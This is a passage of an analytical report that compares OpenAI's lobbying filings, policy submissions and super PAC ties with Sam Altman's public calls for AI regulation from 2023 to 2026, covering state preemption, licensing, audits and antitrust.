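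In OpenAI's March 2025 submission, Lehane cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and argued that differing state rules would slow American companies down. He proposed a voluntary partnership, run by the Commerce Department, in which companies would work with the government on testing and national security risks. In return, they would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

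The main weakness of this proposal is that it would override state laws without putting binding national rules in their place. A company could escape a state safety requirement by joining a program with no fixed obligations. OpenAI argues that safety testing needs federal expertise, including classified information that states don't have. That is a good reason to create a federal testing program, but not to override state laws before national requirements exist.

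The October 2025 submission narrowed the request somewhat. Lehane again wanted Congress to shield companies from state laws on frontier model safety, this time if they worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. But he described states as useful places to try out policies on child safety, education and jobs. He said any future federal rules should have flexible standards, regular reviews and expiry dates, but proposed no specific safety requirement. He also argued that federal regulation should not move faster than agreed technical standards.

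In May 2025, between the two submissions, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that moratorium. OpenAI's written proposals were much narrower than the moratorium, because they covered only frontier model rules and only companies that joined the federal program.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that instructed federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project mentions OpenAI's support for preemption and the order in the same sentence, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI's lobbying caused the order. The order also fell short of the preemption OpenAI had asked for. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote to his March submission that preemption requires an act of Congress.

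The Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI backed the June 2, 2026 order and worked on it with the White House. The order lets AI companies voluntarily give the government their models for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. This resembles the voluntary testing OpenAI proposed in March 2025, but the group does not mention any protection from state law in exchange.

With preemption stalled in Congress, OpenAI has also pursued similar laws in large states, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism." The aim is for enough big states to adopt compatible rules that companies get something close to a national standard without a federal law. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI helped weaken bills in California and New York, then in May 2026 endorsed an Illinois bill modeled on the resulting laws. Supporters could reasonably call this a way to get common safety rules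 sooner, while critics see it as a way to make the weakest acceptable version the national norm.

### Antitrust

Antitrust appears to be a newer subject. Gold reports that AI labs were discussing it in the third quarter of 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI was one of them or what the labs wanted.

One possible explanation is their cooperation against distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Competitors that exchange information can face antitrust claims, so the companies may want assurance that this cooperation is legal. They could also be responding to concerns about their own market power.

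## Does the lobbying fit Altman's calls for regulation?

OpenAI's known lobbying fits what Altman has asked for since 2025 much better than what he asked for in 2023. In 2023 he told the Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models, but none of the bills in OpenAI's filings appears to include licensing. By 2025 he was arguing against any requirement to vet models before release. OpenAI proposed binding federal safety rules in June 2026, though its published proposals don't include licensing.

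### The 2023 and 2025 testimony

Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

He was firmer under questioning. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a license, Altman replied, "Yeah. We've been calling for this." He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away. Senator John Kennedy then asked which rules he would make, and Altman proposed:

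- a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities
- safety standards, with tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control
- independent audits.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous." Asked whether the government's standards agency should set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

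He also objected to separate state rules. PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* quotes him as saying it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations." He preferred a single "light touch" federal framework.

Altman's 2023 testimony is compatible with a preference for federal rules, but it conflicts with his later objection to vetting. In 2023 he wanted models to pass tests before release, and two years later he rejected a milder requirement. Fortune (2025) called the second testimony "worlds away" from the first.

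### Positions in 2026

OpenAI backed President Trump's June 2, 2026 executive order on voluntary testing before release. A day later, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called the order "another important step forward."

The blueprint went further than the order. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi lists the blueprint's main requirements as risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting, security for model weights, whistleblower protections and liability for harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would enforce them. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier AI safety.

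Altman still opposed government approval of models and urged lawmakers to reject it and to fund testing by the Commerce Department, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). The blueprint includes a federal review of new models, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warns that the review would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The institute also points out that the blueprint offers a single principle on liability but no workable standard.

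Altman spent June 3 in Washington. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026) describes plans for talks at the White House, and Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* lists meetings with House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Bernie Sanders. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Semafor that before Trump's order "we were willing to talk." If she meant that the order had set back negotiations, OpenAI made the law Altman wanted harder to pass by supporting the order.

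In July Altman again told reporters that he supported federal legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). In early September he called the government's voluntary review of OpenAI's new model, Astra, a "productive process," according to Axios's *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

OpenAI then said that voluntary measures were not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9 to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted common testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. Companies would also have to monitor their models for behavior that violates human intent, and promptly notify any organization whose security a model had breached.

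The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) adds mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" to the list. These gates would come close to the tests Altman proposed in 2023. But Lehane mentions such a gate only as something OpenAI had introduced before Astra's wider use inside the company, and he doesn't ask Congress to require one.

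Altman wrote on September 14 that he would welcome "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI." Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman did not think companies needed to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for such an exemption so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown. His request is a more likely reason for the AI labs' antitrust discussions that quarter than model copying is.

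OpenAI supported both weaker and stronger proposals in Congress that month. Gold and Wu (2026) found OpenAI the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself. A day later, Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

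CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. It may be the first time OpenAI has backed one in a bill, but Altman proposed mandatory audits to Kennedy in 2023.

On November 1, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would soon propose "speed limits," meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, and lobby Congress more aggressively for them.

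### The statements and the lobbying, by date

| Date | Public position | Lobbying and policy requests |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman proposes licenses, tests before release and audits | OpenAI has no registered lobbyists, though DLA Piper helps prepare his testimony |
| Late 2023 and 2024 | OpenAI supports bills on research computing and federal testing, and opposes California's SB 1047 | Filings name six bills, on subjects such as transparency, risk management and election deepfakes |
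| March to May 2025 | Altman rejects mandatory vetting and asks for one light federal framework | Lehane asks the White House for a voluntary testing program and protection from state safety rules |
| June 2026 | OpenAI backs the voluntary testing order and proposes binding federal rules, while Altman opposes release approvals | Altman meets congressional leaders of both parties |
| September 2026 | OpenAI asks for mandatory rules and backs parts of the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's lobbying spending reaches a record for the quarter |

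The biggest mismatch is in late 2023 and 2024. OpenAI hired lobbyists less than five months after Altman called for licensing, but the filings show no sign that they pursued it. Of the six bills, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act came closest, with its risk assessments and transparency reports. But a company can file a report without needing permission to release a model, and OpenAI's support for that bill is unconfirmed. OpenAI is known to have endorsed only one of the six, the CREATE AI Act, which had nothing to do with licensing.

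OpenAI publicized its support for other bills but did not campaign publicly for licensing, which suggests that licensing was not a priority. Its lobbyists could still have discussed licensing under a broader heading.

OpenAI's lobbying matched Altman's public position most closely in spring 2025. Lehane's March submission and Altman's May testimony both favored federal action over state rules, and neither supported a binding federal check before release.

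OpenAI's later requests on copyright also differ from Altman's 2023 testimony. Altman told Senator Marsha Blackburn that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used." In March 2025, OpenAI asked the government to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. This did not break a promise, because Altman had not agreed when Blackburn asked him to commit to getting consent first. But creators who cannot refuse to have their work used for training have much less control than he implied.

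### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for OpenAI's record, each with a prediction that the others don't make.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its position to suit the politics | Its demands weaken or strengthen when political conditions change |
| OpenAI always wanted one federal standard | It accepts strict rules if they are uniform, and resists state rules that differ from the rest |
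| Licensing would have protected an established company | It keeps seeking rules that burden smaller competitors, whoever is in power |

**Political change.** The best evidence for this explanation is the timing of Altman's two testimonies. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that senators under Biden wanted to discuss reining in AI, while the 2025 hearing was about building it. Altman's position moved in the same direction.

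The change of president can't fully explain OpenAI's shift on regulation, because the company was already opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have imposed security requirements and legal liability on frontier developers. OpenAI told the state legislature that it would hamper the industry, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, before Trump's election. This is consistent with OpenAI backing away from regulation once binding rules became likely.

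The same idea does not explain September 2026 well, when OpenAI asked for binding rules just as Congress was considering several. The political explanation can also account for that request, because the White House had changed its position. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the administration's new concern about AI risks to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Democrats also looked likely to win the House in November, and VandeHei and Allen describe OpenAI's plans as an attempt "to get in sync with the new Washington."

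Lehane writes that the recent jump in capabilities is why OpenAI now supports some state bills it had not endorsed before. This is plausible for 2026, when Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity risk. But growing capabilities can't explain the whole record, because models also became far more capable between 2023 and 2025, while Altman's demands became weaker.

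OpenAI was not alone in changing its position. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider turn away from safety and toward investment and adoption, both in the United States and at international meetings.

OpenAI has been fairly consistent in preferring national rules. Altman proposed a federal agency in 2023 and a federal framework in 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* asked California to align its rules with federal and global ones. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* treats matching state laws as a step toward a national system.

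This would explain how OpenAI could oppose SB 1047 but support later state laws that resemble one another. In August 2026, it asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53, the state's frontier safety law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53, according to The Next Web.

But wanting one standard does not explain how strict that standard should be. A license, a light framework and mandatory audits could all be national rules, and Altman or OpenAI has supported each of them. In 2025 the "one standard" would have been very weak, because the federal testing that OpenAI wanted California to recognize was voluntary. In his 2023 opening statement and his exchange with Graham, Altman also did not ask Congress to override state laws.

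Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. If OpenAI still backs the bill, preemption matters less to the company than this explanation implies, but withdrawing its support over state laws would make the explanation more convincing.

Licensing could have protected OpenAI's position, because a license can keep competitors out and OpenAI was one of the few companies near the frontier in 2023. Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he couldn't recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them." The Next Web makes a similar criticism of the September 2026 proposals, arguing that large labs already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply.

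Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and exempt startups and small developers. Altman's 2023 proposal also had a capability threshold. Such a threshold would protect a small company far from the frontier but do little for one about to reach it, the kind of competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear.

The other witnesses in 2023 complicate the argument that licensing is a way for leading AI companies to protect themselves. IBM, a long-established company, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry with no leading AI company to protect, supported an agency and a safety review before wide release.

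The bigger problem with the idea that Altman proposed licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors is that he later dropped the proposal. By his 2025 testimony, ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, so OpenAI had more to protect than in 2023. He may have decided that a license would slow OpenAI's own releases too much, but in that case protection from competitors was not the deciding factor. Licensing might well have helped OpenAI, but that doesn't prove Altman proposed it for that reason.

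Political change best explains why OpenAI wanted stricter rules at some times than at others, and its wish for a single standard best explains why it preferred federal rules. The effects of politics and technology are harder to separate in 2026, because the administration's position and the models' capabilities changed within months of each other.

### "A massive lobbying campaign"

In June 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had not been in "a massive lobbying campaign." The filings support him if OpenAI is compared with the largest technology companies. OpenAI reported spending about $6 million in its first ten quarters of federal lobbying, while Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

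OpenAI did have a lobbying campaign, though whether it was "massive" depends on the comparison. The company had its own lobbyists and several outside firms, its quarterly spending had almost quadrupled since late 2023, and it had sent the White House detailed requests. Altman was also meeting congressional leaders that month.

OpenAI also benefits from lobbying by industry groups. Axios reports that the Data Center Coalition, whose many members include OpenAI, spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier. OpenAI paid only part of that total.

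The remark has become harder to defend since June. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that the company was adding policy staff and planned a more aggressive effort in Congress after the midterm elections.

### Leading the Future

The largest sums connected to OpenAI's leaders are in election spending, which lobbying reports exclude. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna have donated to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against state AI rules. The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also back it. The Next Web reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million for Florida's race for governor.

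TechCentral.ie puts Leading the Future's funds for the 2026 midterms at $100 million, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, later reported $140 million. The higher figure is about 19 times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 through the first half of 2026, but it includes money from all the group's donors, so it can't be treated as Brockman's contribution, let alone OpenAI's.

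OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026) says the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and has no employee-funded PAC. It describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal. It also says that OpenAI does not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations," and that no outside political group represents the company's views.

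Brockman's personal money is separate from OpenAI's. He can spend it on causes that the company doesn't support, and OpenAI has endorsed state bills while the super PAC campaigns against state rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out this contrast between Lehane's "reverse federalism" and the super PAC's push for preemption.

But OpenAI and Leading the Future both want federal law to displace at least some state AI laws. Brockman helps run OpenAI, and the company could benefit if candidates backed by the group win. His gifts are therefore relevant to how much political influence OpenAI's leaders have, even though they are weak evidence of what the company's lobbyists ask for.

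OpenAI's denial is also limited to super PACs, candidates and campaigns. It does not mention donations to nonprofit advocacy groups, which can also try to influence elections and policy. The company says it will be transparent if its approach to political donations changes.
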